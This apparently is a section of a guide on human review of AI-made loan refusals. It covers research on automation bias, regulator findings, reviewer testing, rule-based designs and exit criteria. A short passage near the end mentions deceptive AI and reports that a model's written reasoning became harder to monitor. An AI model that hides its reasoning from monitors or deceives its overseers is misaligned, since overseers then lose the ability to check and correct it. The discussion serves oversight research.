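$$g\approx\frac{\text{average performance together}-\text{average performance of the comparison}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

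People with AI did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, with a *g* of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). If performance follows a bell curve, the combination's average result would rank at about the 41st percentile of results from the better one alone. For tasks in which people chose among fixed options, as a loan officer does, the combination did slightly worse, with a *g* of −0.27.

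Most of those AI systems were older than today's language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, which covers 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures are provisional. But the earlier analysis found the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of studies.

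### When people improve the results

The averages hide a large difference. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination beat both of them, with a *g* of 0.46 in the 2024 analysis. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own, with a *g* of −0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same screen layout and the same pool of participants for different tasks:

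| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% correct | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it can't. That is a hypothesis, but it fits the lender's two problems quite well. A loan officer can read a payslip more reliably than a language model that confuses pay before and after deductions, so she should catch many of those errors. She is probably worse than the credit score at predicting repayment from a long list of past debts. If the lender asks her to second-guess a score of 0.87, its decisions may well get worse.

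The lender could therefore give the officer only the parts of the job that she does better. Only three of the 106 experiments divided the work this way in advance, and their results were too uncertain to show a benefit. In the 2026 analysis, combinations that divided the work did better than those that didn't. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the division caused the improvement, because the experiments differed in other ways.

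### Whether explanations help the reviewer

Showing the officer why the system refused an applicant might help her spot a bad reason. Bansal and colleagues (2020) tested this idea in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, with about 100 online workers in each group. The workers either judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or answered questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as the workers.

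On the beer reviews, people alone got 82% right and the AI alone got 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence level got 89%. When they also saw highlighted words explaining the answer, they got 88%, which was not a significant difference. For the beer reviews and the law school questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, seemingly because they made people more willing to agree with it either way.

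Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways to make people think before agreeing with an AI. They analysed the answers of 199 people who had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a picture of a meal and replace it. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw them only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

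| What participants saw | Right ingredient, all questions | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Suggestion and explanation after a step that made them think | 57% | 27% |

The extra step more than tripled the share of the AI's errors that people corrected, without lowering their overall score. But on the questions the AI got wrong, they still did much worse than people who had never seen its suggestion. The results of the three kinds of extra step didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that recording your own answer first is better than waiting.

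Explanations can help if they make the answer easy to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies in which 731 people had to find the true exit of a maze. The AI's suggestion was right 80% of the time. In one version, the AI explained its suggestion by highlighting a path through the maze, and when the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

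In the largest mazes, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw only the AI's answer. The path made no clear difference in the small and medium mazes. It also helped less when the AI described it in words, such as "left, up, right", which took more effort to check. In a separate study, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they earned more for correct answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it.

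For the lender, the equivalent of the highlighted path is a picture of the payslip that marks the line the language model used. The officer can see in a few seconds whether that line shows pay before or after deductions. A list of Shapley values takes much longer to check, and she may find it convincing without checking it.

### Whether professionals do better

Many of these experiments used online workers who had nothing at stake, so trained officers may defer to an AI less often than the results suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four others, all of which tested experts on tasks that matched their work. The survey's explanation is that participants in many of the other studies had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly.

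Expertise alone does not make human review effective, however. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from an AI. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

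Wrong advice did less damage in two recent studies that asked people for their own judgment first. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgment about whether the share was above 25%. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. One group switched from their first answer to the AI's wrong one in 3.9% of cases, and the other did so in 9.0%.

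These percentages aren't comparable with the radiologists' results because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI's advice was right or the expert already agreed with it. The share of wrong advice that experts accepted must therefore have been higher than 7%. The AI led the medical experts to correct 29 of their own errors but give up 38 correct judgments. Experts under time pressure didn't give in to wrong advice more often, but when they did, their estimates were further from the truth.

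Experiments may also make reviewers more alert than they would be at work, because the AI is wrong more often. It was wrong in 30% of the mammogram cases, 25% of the meals and 20% of the mazes. The lender's system is wrong in perhaps 6% of refusals, so an officer could agree with it for an hour without making a mistake, and might stop checking its decisions.

### Professionals who oversaw a discriminatory AI

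The experiment closest to the lender's situation comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or played a game about repaying money, and the professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed.

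The researchers randomly assigned the professionals to three groups. One had no AI, one had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and one had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the group with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but they still followed it as much as the other group followed the fair AI.

Without AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference, but the generic AI led to discrimination against women and Italians, even though a person made the final choice.

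When the AI rated one applicant two grades higher than the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, though most would have earned more by always following the AI. They overrode it partly because of their own biases, such as the Germans' preference for German applicants. So people can override a system often and still pass on its bias, while adding some of their own.

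In interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. They also complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the project, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The lender could do this by showing officers how often they approve comparable applicants of different genders or nationalities.

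### The UK regulator's findings on recruitment

Organisations may believe that a person is making their decisions when software is. In 2026, the UK's ICO published findings from 30 employers that used automated recruitment tools. Most thought the tools only supported hiring managers' decisions, but according to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the evidence indicated that employers were using them to make solely automated decisions.

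The tools typically scored candidates on how well they suited a job, and managers looked at the scores on a dashboard and picked people for the next stage. Employers couldn't consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when many people applied. The regulator describes one employer whose tool labelled candidates red, amber or green. The manager could see everyone's answers and had been trained to review all the scores. But she concentrated on the green candidates, looked at some of the amber ones and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them.

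The red candidates received solely automated decisions, even though a person clicked the button, while the green candidates in the same process may have received real consideration. The lender would have a similar problem if its officers carefully read the files just below the cut-off and confirmed the remaining refusals in bulk.

UK law gives applicants extra safeguards when a decision lacks meaningful human involvement. The regulator considers involvement meaningful if someone can really influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Involvement isn't meaningful if that person applies the system's result without considering whether it is appropriate. An employer meets the test if a recruiter goes through every candidate's score, profile and answers, has other material such as CVs, and then decides.

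The test applies to each candidate. Employers can't satisfy it by citing the specialists who helped design the scoring model, because those specialists did that work long before anyone applied.

Organisations' reports about their own reviews are weak evidence. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites government research in which 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said they checked its outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. Most of the recruiters would probably also have said that they checked the outputs.

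### Cigna's 1.2 seconds a case

The time reviewers spend on a case can show that they aren't really reviewing it. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, had refused to pay more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had flagged claims in which the treatment didn't match the insurer's list of accepted diagnoses, and doctors signed off on the refusals in batches.

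Cigna disputed this account, saying that the software was a simple code-matching tool that didn't use AI, and that the reviews took place after treatment and so didn't deny anyone care. But patients could still receive the bill, and whether the software counts as AI doesn't affect whether a doctor considered the claim. At 1.2 seconds each, one loan officer could get through all 3,000 of the lender's monthly refusals in an hour.

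Nobody can read a payslip, a bank statement and a credit history in one second. Above that, a longer review isn't necessarily a better one, because the reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else.

### A procedure for reviewing refusals

The lender can use these findings to design its reviews. For each refusal that it has decided to review, the officer and the software go through the following steps:

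1. The screen shows the evidence without the score or the agent's recommendation. The officer sees the application, the payslips, the bank statement and the lender's written policy.

2. The officer works out the monthly income herself and records whether she would approve the loan, with her main reason. The software locks this first judgment so that she can't edit it later.

3. The screen then shows what the system decided and the figures it used, next to the documents they came from. If the system entered 2,300 and the officer read 3,200, the software highlights the difference.

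4. The officer makes her final decision and writes a short reason that refers to something in the file, such as "repayments would take 45% of income, limit 40%". She does this whether she agrees with the system or not.

5. If she disagrees with the system, her decision takes effect. She doesn't need a manager's permission, and the lender doesn't set a target for how often officers should agree.

The first two steps are meant to keep the system's answer from influencing the officer before she has read the file. But she already knows that the system refused everyone in her queue. The lender should mix in some applications that the system approved. Her reviews of these would also show whether the approvals were sound.

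The locked judgment lets the lender find the cases in which an officer changed her mind after seeing the system's answer and ask someone else which answer was right. If officers gave up 38 correct judgments and corrected only 29 errors, as in *Stuck on Suggestions*, showing them the system's answer would do more harm than good. The lender could then skip the third step and send any disagreement between officer and system to a second officer, who would see neither answer. If officer and system disagreed in 10% of 3,000 monthly cases, second reviews of ten minutes each would add 50 hours of work a month.

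Requiring a reason for both answers matters because people avoid extra work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels and were less likely to correct errors when doing so took extra effort. If the lender's officers had to write a paragraph to approve a loan but could refuse it with one click, they would have an incentive to refuse.

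The evidence for the fifth step is more indirect, because none of these experiments tested what happens when a manager questions every disagreement. But if people weigh drawbacks against benefits, as Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest, an officer who expects an argument each time she overrules the system will do it less often. Authority to overrule is also not enough by itself. Green points out that judges and other officials already have it in most high-stakes settings and often use it badly. The lender needs to tell officers what counts as a good reason to overrule, such as a wrong figure or a relevant fact the system didn't have, and what doesn't, such as a good feeling about the applicant.

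### How many reviewers the lender needs

A good procedure fails if nobody has time to follow it. Suppose a review takes 10 minutes, and a full-time officer can spend 120 hours a month on reviews after holidays, training and other work. To review all 3,000 refusals, the lender needs

$$\frac{3{,}000\times10}{60}=500\text{ hours},\qquad\frac{500}{120}\approx4.2\text{ people}$$

In practice, the review team needs five people. When one is away for a month, the other four can review only 2,880 of the 3,000 cases that arrive, so the backlog grows by 120.

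If the lender assigns only one person, she has

$$\frac{120\times60}{3{,}000}=2.4\text{ minutes per case}$$

The reviewer might compare one income figure with a payslip in that time, but she can't assess a whole application. The lender could still record that a person reviewed every refusal, though many of those refusals would probably count as solely automated under the UK regulator's test.

Ten minutes may also be too short for a difficult file. The earlier cost calculation used £20 for a fresh decision, which is 37.5 minutes of work at £32 an hour. Deciding all 3,000 refusals afresh at that pace would take 1,875 hours, or nearly 16 people. Reviewing only the 1,000 borderline refusals at 10 minutes each would take 1.4 people.

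The lender should decide beforehand what happens when applications surge, so that officers don't start skimming files. It could limit the number of cases each officer reviews per day and let the rest wait, or suspend new applications. Managers have to make that choice because officers can't. Green warns that oversight policies tend to shift the blame for a system's failures onto front-line staff, who have little control over its design. If an officer misses an error in the 2.4 minutes she has for a file, the person who gave her 3,000 files is more responsible than she is.

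### Testing reviewers with known errors

The lender can measure how many errors its officers catch by inserting cases in which it already knows the system's answer is wrong.

To make a test case, someone outside the review team takes an old application that the lender correctly approved and introduces one realistic error. For example, she can replace the applicant's gross income with take-home pay, or attach another person's missed payment to the file. She then reruns the score to make sure the error leads to a refusal. The file goes into the normal queue under a new name, and the software blocks any letter or payment that the officer's decision would trigger. Officers should know that the lender uses test cases, but not which cases they are.

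The test cases should resemble the system's real errors. If they all have an income of zero, officers will catch them easily and the lender will learn nothing. The lender also needs to insert some correct refusals, because otherwise an officer who approved everyone would get a perfect score.

Suppose the lender inserts 40 wrong refusals in a month and officers catch 16. The catch rate is 40%, and the Wilson interval used earlier for the reconstruction test runs from about 26% to 55%. In the earlier calculation, reviewing the borderline refusals paid for itself if officers caught at least 19% of the errors. The whole interval is above 19%, so that review is probably worthwhile. Reviewing every refusal required about 45%, which is inside the interval, so the lender can't tell yet whether that would pay for itself. To narrow the interval, it could insert 40 cases a month for four months. If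 officers caught 64 of the 160, the interval would be about 33% to 48%.

If officers also catch 40% of real errors, they would miss 108 of the month's 180 wrong refusals. A lender that describes such a review as a safeguard should also mention that most errors get past it.

Officers may also catch some kinds of error far more often than others, which the total doesn't show. Perhaps they caught 14 of 20 misread payslips but only 2 of 20 missed payments that belonged to someone else. They can see the right income on the payslip, but nothing in the file shows whose missed payment it was. More training wouldn't help them catch the second kind of error. The lender would have to give officers the original credit report or find a way for software to check it.

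Forty cases are too few to rank individual officers. With five officers, each would see about eight cases, and an officer who caught three of eight could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 14% to 69%. The lender should use the results to improve the review process and to show officers what they missed. If it used them to punish officers, they might start overturning every refusal that looked like a test.

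### Why the override rate proves little

Many organisations report how often reviewers overrule the system, because they can count this without knowing which decisions were right. European and UK guidance encourages them to pay attention to this rate. Green notes regulators' warning that decisions may count as solely automated if people agree with an algorithm too often.

An override rate mixes two different things. If a share $e$ of the refusals is wrong, and officers overturn a share $c$ of the wrong refusals and a share $f$ of the correct ones, then

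$$\text{override rate}=e\,c+(1-e)\,f$$

Very different officers can have the same rate. With 180 wrong refusals among 3,000, all three of these teams overrule the system 128 times, or 4.3% of the time:

| Team | Wrong refusals overturned (of 180) | Correct refusals overturned (of 2,820) |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 120 | 8 |
| As in the earlier cost calculation | 72 | 56 |
| Choosing at random | 8 | 120 |

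The override rate also changes when the system's accuracy does. Suppose the lender fixes the payslip errors and the number of wrong refusals falls from 180 to 30. A team that still catches 40% of the errors and wrongly overturns 2% of the correct refusals would overturn about 71 refusals, or 2.4% of the total. The officers would be working as well as before, but someone who saw only the override rate might think they had stopped paying attention.

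A target would make this worse, because officers could meet it by overturning refusals at random. Green argues that if an organisation trusts an algorithm so little that it wants people to overrule it regularly, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

An override rate of zero can be a warning. If careful staff have found that 6% of a random sample of refusals were wrong, and reviewers overturned none of last month's 3,000 refusals, the reviewers almost certainly weren't checking them. To interpret any other rate, the lender has to know whether the overrides were right. A second officer could decide random samples of the overturned and upheld refusals again, without seeing what the system or the first officer decided.

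## Restoring explanations and deciding when the person can step back

Loan officers can catch some of the lender's wrong refusals, but their reviews don't make the system any easier to explain. Before they can step back, the lender has to repair whatever stops it from explaining its decisions. Different faults need different repairs:

| Fault | Repair | What the repair can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing records | Store a full decision record from now on | Bring back evidence about past decisions |
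| A provider that withholds versions or logs | Better contract terms, or another provider | Show why the model produced an output |
| A credit score that nobody can read | An interpretable model | Explain refusals by the old score |
| A language model that decides cases | Let the model extract facts and written rules decide | Guarantee that the facts are right |

### Records, providers and scores

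Better logging is usually the quickest way to restore explanations. If the lender starts saving payslips, input values and model versions on 1 March, it should be able to reconstruct most refusals from that day on. But someone it refused in February may complain in May, and the records of her case will still be missing. The lender therefore needs officers who can decide such cases again until people refused before March can no longer complain.

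A provider may reject the contract terms that the lender needs, especially if the lender is a small customer. The lender can then change providers or run an open-weight model on its own servers, where nobody else can alter or withdraw the version it uses. Withdrawal can prevent retesting. Simpson and colleagues, for example, tested GPT-5.3 in March 2026 but couldn't repeat the test in April because OpenAI no longer offered a model under that name.

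Replacing the credit score takes longer, since the lender has to check on its own past loans how much less accurate a readable model would be. It can run the new model alongside the old one for a month without using the new model's results to decide applications. If the two models give different results for 200 of the 10,000 applications, officers can read those 200 files before the lender switches. The lender should also keep a working copy of the old score for as long as it keeps the records of the refusals, or it won't be able to replay those decisions.

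### Letting the model read and written rules decide

The agent that refused the shipping worker did two jobs. It read his documents, and it decided whether to lend to him. The lender can let it keep the first job and give the second to ordinary software:

1. The model fills in a fixed form with his income before deductions, his existing repayments and his time in the job. For each fact, it names the document and copies the exact words it relied on.
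2. Software checks that those words appear in the document. If they don't, or if the model found no value, the file goes to a loan officer.
3. Written rules decide the rest. One of them might refuse any loan whose repayments would take more than 40% of the applicant's income.

If the repayments would take 45% of his income, the refusal letter can give that figure, the limit and the payslip line the income came from. The form has no space for his employer's name, so the rules can't use it, but the name could affect how the model reads the rest of the file.

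This design also produces better records. Solozobov compared four kinds of system and judged that a rule engine automatically supplies five of the six groups of information an investigator needs, while an AI agent fully supplies none. He didn't test this on working systems.

### Tests of the divided design

In *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses*, Hamotskyi, Gautam and Hänig (2026) divided the work in a similar way for the German central bank. The bank lends against securities such as bonds only if they meet all its criteria, which it has to check in prospectuses that can run to hundreds of pages. The researchers used six criteria, including the currency and whether other debts rank ahead of the security. Language models extracted the relevant values and judged whether each criterion was met, and ordinary code combined the results. For the simpler criteria,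 the judging model received only the extracted values, which kept it from relying on other information, such as prior knowledge of the issuer.

Hamotskyi and colleagues tested two language models on 145 prospectuses. The models led to the right decision 82% and 84% of the time, compared with 60% for an earlier system that tagged passages of text. About 90% of the securities they accepted were eligible, but they rejected 18% to 20% of the eligible ones, because missing a single criterion was enough for rejection. The researchers regard this as cautious, since staff can look at the rejected documents again. If a lender refused every applicant whose payslip the model couldn't read, it would protect itself but could turn away people who qualify.

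Hölter, Geis and colleagues (2026) handled missing information differently in *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification*. In their system, code checks which fee catalogue applied on the day of treatment, whether the bill exceeds a maximum quantity and whether two billed items exclude each other. The language model only judges whether the doctor's notes support each item, contradict it or leave out a required detail. It must quote the notes whenever it answers "support" or "contradict". Without a valid quote, the system can't approve the bill.

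The researchers compared this with giving the same model the notes, the bill and the whole catalogue in a single request. They ran four open-weight models once each on 36 invented bills:

| Model | Correct, divided | Correct, single request | Wrongly approved, divided | Wrongly approved, single request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 28 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| MedGemma 27B | 22 | 19 | 5 | 14 |
| Qwen3 14B | 33 | 32 | 0 | 2 |
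| Qwen3 4B | 28 | 32 | 1 | 0 |

Dividing the work made two models more accurate and two less accurate. Some of the lost accuracy came from the quotation check, which threw out 21 judgments across two versions of the divided system, 19 of them correct. In one case, the notes explicitly recorded that an examination had not taken place. Gemma correctly classified this as contradicting the bill but supplied no quote, so the system returned "not evaluable" instead of rejecting the bill. A lender that sent such files to an officer would pay for some unnecessary reviews but wouldn't refuse anyone because of a failed quotation check.

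The divided system did make decisions consistent with their stated reasons. When Qwen3 14B handled a whole bill at once, it noted that one billed code had no applicable rule and approved the bill anyway. This can't happen in the divided system, where code derives the result from the recorded findings. Telling the models exactly what to look for also helped. Of the items with a missing detail, the four models together identified 44 out of 56 when they saw the catalogue's list of required details, and 29 without it.

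Simpson and colleagues, who sell a rule engine, ran a larger test on 949 questions from nine tasks in LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracted the facts and the engine applied the rules, and together they answered 900 questions correctly. Sonnet alone got 871 right, and the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 got 879.

The division helped most when a rule combined several conditions. The engine correctly answered 45 of 47 questions about whether a piece of evidence counts as hearsay, while Sonnet alone answered 35 correctly. But the researchers chose three of the nine tasks because they suited the engine, and saw the test questions for those tasks while writing their guidance. On the six tasks they picked at random, the engine's advantage over the two Claude models was too small to rule out chance.

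Written rules are worth having mainly because they let the lender state exactly how the extracted facts led to a refusal. They are unlikely to make its decisions much more accurate.

### Errors that remain after the division

The randomly chosen tasks accounted for 46 of the engine's 49 mistakes on LegalBench. Most of these tasks involved deciding whether a single passage belonged to some category, so the rule only repeated the language model's judgment. The lender would have the same problem with a rule such as "refuse if income is irregular", because the model would decide what counts as irregular. With "refuse if monthly income varied by more than 30%", the model only has to find the monthly figures, and software can calculate the variation and apply the rule.

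Checking the quotation doesn't prove that the model understood it. Hölter and colleagues point out that their check establishes only that the words are in the notes, and they add that even one matching letter can pass. The misread payslip would also pass if 2,300 was printed on it as the pay after deductions. The lender could require the quote to include the label next to the figure. It could also compare the recorded income with the salary payment on the bank statement. If they match, the model has probably recorded take-home pay.

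Small error rates add up when a decision needs several facts. If the model reads each of five facts correctly 97% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all five right in only about 86% of files ($0.97^5$). Some of these errors won't change the decision. Hamotskyi and colleagues give the example of a system that extracts the wrong amount from a prospectus but still correctly concludes that the amount is fixed. The lender should check the facts as well as the decisions, because a wrong fact that did no harm this month could cause a refusal next month.

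The rules can also be wrong. Simpson and colleagues say their engine guarantees only that software applies the written rules correctly, not that the rules express what the law or policy means. A wrong rule produces the same wrong decision every time, although a consistent mistake is easier to find.

Rules that count warning signs need particular care. Wu (2026), in *Split the Labor*, shows that a fixed number of signs means different things depending on how many documents the model has read. Suppose the lender's model checks documents for signs that an applicant has lost his job. It flags 90% of documents when he has lost it and 20% when he hasn't, and 20% of such applicants really have lost their jobs. If $k$ of $n$ documents carry a flag, the odds that he has lost his job are

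$$\frac{0.2}{0.8}\times\left(\frac{0.9}{0.2}\right)^{k}\times\left(\frac{0.1}{0.8}\right)^{n-k}$$

The probability of job loss is about 39% with two flags in three documents, but about 0.1% with two flags in six, because four documents that should have shown a problem did not. A rule that refuses anyone with two flags treats both applicants alike and penalises people for sending more paperwork. The calculation assumes that every document could reveal the job loss and that the model's errors are independent, which may not hold for six payslips from the same employer.

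Wu also tested reading each source separately on 33 cases from a company's own records. With a fallback to the most common answer, this raised the share of the system's labels that were correct from 65% to 77%, but the system missed more of the labels it should have found. The overall score was the same as when the model read everything at once. The sample is too small to settle which approach is better.

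### Whether to wait for better explanation tools

With these repairs, the lender can explain a decision without explaining the language model. It still won't know why the model copied the wrong line of a payslip, or what the agent associated with the shipping company's name. Answering those questions depends on research into how models work internally.

The best-known optimistic forecasts come from Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who made the case for interpretability research in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* cites his estimate that reliably understanding models' internals could take 5 to 10 years. Anthropic also aims for interpretability to reliably detect most problems with a model by 2027, according to ZME Science's *We Don't Know How AI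 Works*.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical. In May 2025, he wrote in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that he didn't expect current approaches, including interpretability, to produce highly reliable ways to check superintelligent systems, though he still thought the research worth investing in. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarised Nanda's view by saying that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead". Nanda said in the 80,000 Hours interview that he had become "a big convert to probes", the small classifiers described earlier. By December 2025, his team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and towards methods that researchers can test on today's models, as Nanda (2025) described in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

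As of October 2026, it is too early to say that Amodei was wrong, because Anthropic's goal is for 2027 and 5 to 10 years from his essay is 2030 to 2035. But the lender has little reason to expect help soon. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, so one existing source of evidence may be getting worse. Even if Anthropic meets its goal, a tool that detects most problems with a model won't necessarily show why the lender refused a particular applicant. The lender would probably also need access to the model's internals, which providers rarely give.

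Waiting is therefore reasonable only for questions the lender can leave unanswered. It doesn't need to know why a model misreads some payslips if it catches the errors. But it shouldn't let an agent refuse loans for years in the hope that somebody will eventually be able to explain the refusals, and it shouldn't use "when better tools arrive" as a condition for ending human review.

### Setting exit criteria in advance

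Exit criteria are the conditions under which the lender will reduce or end its temporary review. It should write them down before the review starts, because managers who have already seen the results can choose a standard that the system happens to meet. The lender's criteria could be:

- **Owner:** one named manager is responsible for both the review and the repair, and controls the budget for both.
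- **End date:** the review lasts six months. If the system hasn't met the criteria by then, it loses the power to refuse loans, unless the board approves an extension and funds the unfinished repair.
- **Reconstruction:** the lender is 95% confident that it would fail to reconstruct fewer than 2% of refusals.
- **Errors:** it is 95% confident that fewer than 2% of refusals are wrong under its own policy. Officers establish this by deciding a random sample again without seeing the system's answers.
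- **Restoring review:** a stated number of errors, or a change to the system, brings full review back without a further meeting.

The lender can check the third condition with the reconstruction test, using refusals made after the repair. It needs 149 successes in a row. If the true failure rate were 2%, a run that long would happen less than 5% of the time:

$$0.98^{149}\approx0.049$$

If the lender wants to allow one failure, it needs 236 cases, because

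$$0.98^{236}+236\times0.02\times0.98^{235}\approx0.049$$

Allowing two failures would require 313 cases. The lender has to choose one of these plans before it opens the first file. If it could draw 149 cases, find one failure and then add 87 more to reach 236, a system with a 2% failure rate would have two chances to pass, and its overall probability of passing would rise from 5% to about 7.5%.

A system that meets the standard can also fail the test. If the true failure rate is 1%, the lender has only a 22% chance of 149 successes in a row, and a 32% chance of at most one failure in 236. The lender should therefore aim for a failure rate well below 2% or plan for a larger sample. With a limit of two hours per file, 149 files could take 298 hours, about two and a half months' work for one investigator. The lender can reuse these files for the error test, which needs the same number of cases.

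### Reducing review in stages

Once the system meets the criteria, the lender can reduce the review step by step:

| Stage | Refusals that officers review each month | When the lender moves on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All 3,000 | The system has met the exit criteria |
| 2 | The 1,000 closest to the cut-off and a random 200 of the others | Two months without a reason to restore full review |
| 3 | A random 150, and every case the rules can't settle | This stage continues while the system runs |

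In the third stage, officers should decide the sampled cases from scratch before the letters go out. The lender could restore full review if 7 or more of the 150 refusals are found to be wrong. If the true error rate is 2%, the sample would reach 7 by chance in about 3% of months. If the rate rises back to 6%, it would reach 7 in about 80% of months, assuming the officers judge the sampled cases correctly.

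A sample of 150 is much worse at finding rare errors. Suppose a new payslip format causes six wrong refusals a month. Each has a 5% chance of being in the sample, so the chance that at least one of them is there is

$$1-0.95^6\approx26\%$$

If officers skim the files and notice only 40% of errors, the chance of finding one falls to about 11%. Even with perfect reviewers, the lender has about a 16% chance of finding none of these errors in six months, by which time it will have wrongly refused 36 people. It can improve its chances by reviewing extra cases from groups where new errors are likely, such as applicants with unfamiliar documents.

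The language model's behavior can change even when its name stays the same, and the lender shouldn't rely on the sample to detect this. It can keep a few hundred old payslips with known incomes and run them through the model every day. If the results change, or if the lender itself changes the model, the prompt or the lending policy, the affected cases should go back to full review until a new sample shows that the system still meets the criteria.

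### When review never ends or ends too soon

Temporary review can become permanent because nobody pays for the repair. Reviewing all 3,000 refusals costs the lender £24,000 a month, while 150 fresh decisions at £20 each would cost £3,000. A £90,000 repair would pay for itself in a little over four months, ignoring the cost of the cases the rules can't settle. But if the lending department pays for the officers and the technology department would have to pay for the repair, neither may want to act. One manager should therefore control both budgets. The lender should also have to stop automated refusals if it misses the end date, because a date it can extend without consequence won't put much pressure on anyone.

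A low override rate doesn't show that few refusals are wrong, so the lender can also end the review too soon if it relies on how rarely officers overrule the system. Solozobov notes that no one can tell from decision records alone whether a human review was real or ceremonial. Before reducing review because of a low override rate, the lender needs the results of its inserted test cases and of the fresh decisions on its random sample.

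Ending the review can also change the lender's legal position. If officers were really deciding the cases, refusals become solely automated when the officers step back, and the EU or UK rules on such decisions apply. The lender should have the explanations and the appeals process ready before it sends the first unreviewed letter.

### Where a person must remain and how to keep reviewers competent

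Some cases will always need a person. Applicants refused by software often have a legal right to human intervention, so the lender needs someone with the authority to change the result. A person also has to decide when the documents conflict, when a required fact is missing, or when the policy requires discretion that nobody has written down as a rule. Where a wrong decision would do severe and lasting harm, even a system that passes the test may make too many mistakes, since an error rate of 2% would still mean 60 wrong refusals a month.

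The people who handle these cases will probably become less skilled as the system takes over the routine ones. An officer who reads 600 files a month learns what ordinary payslips look like and notices an odd one. If the lender spreads the 150 sampled cases among the same five officers, each will read only 30 a month. They may also forget the lending policy or miss changes made after they stopped using it every day. Newly hired officers may never have decided an ordinary application without the system.

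The lender can measure this by continuing to insert test cases and comparing the officers' catch rate with the rate during full review. It may have to combine several months' results, because a few test cases a month won't show a gradual decline. It could also give the sampled cases to two officers instead of five. At 37.5 minutes each, 150 fresh decisions take about 94 hours a month, enough to keep two people in regular practice. They should decide whole applications from the documents, including some that the system approved, because only checking the system's answers wouldn't keep them in practice at reaching their own.

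Two officers can't restore full review, though, because it takes more than four full-time people. The lender could have staff from other departments decide a batch of applications every few months so they are ready to help. Otherwise, it should plan to suspend automated refusals when errors return.
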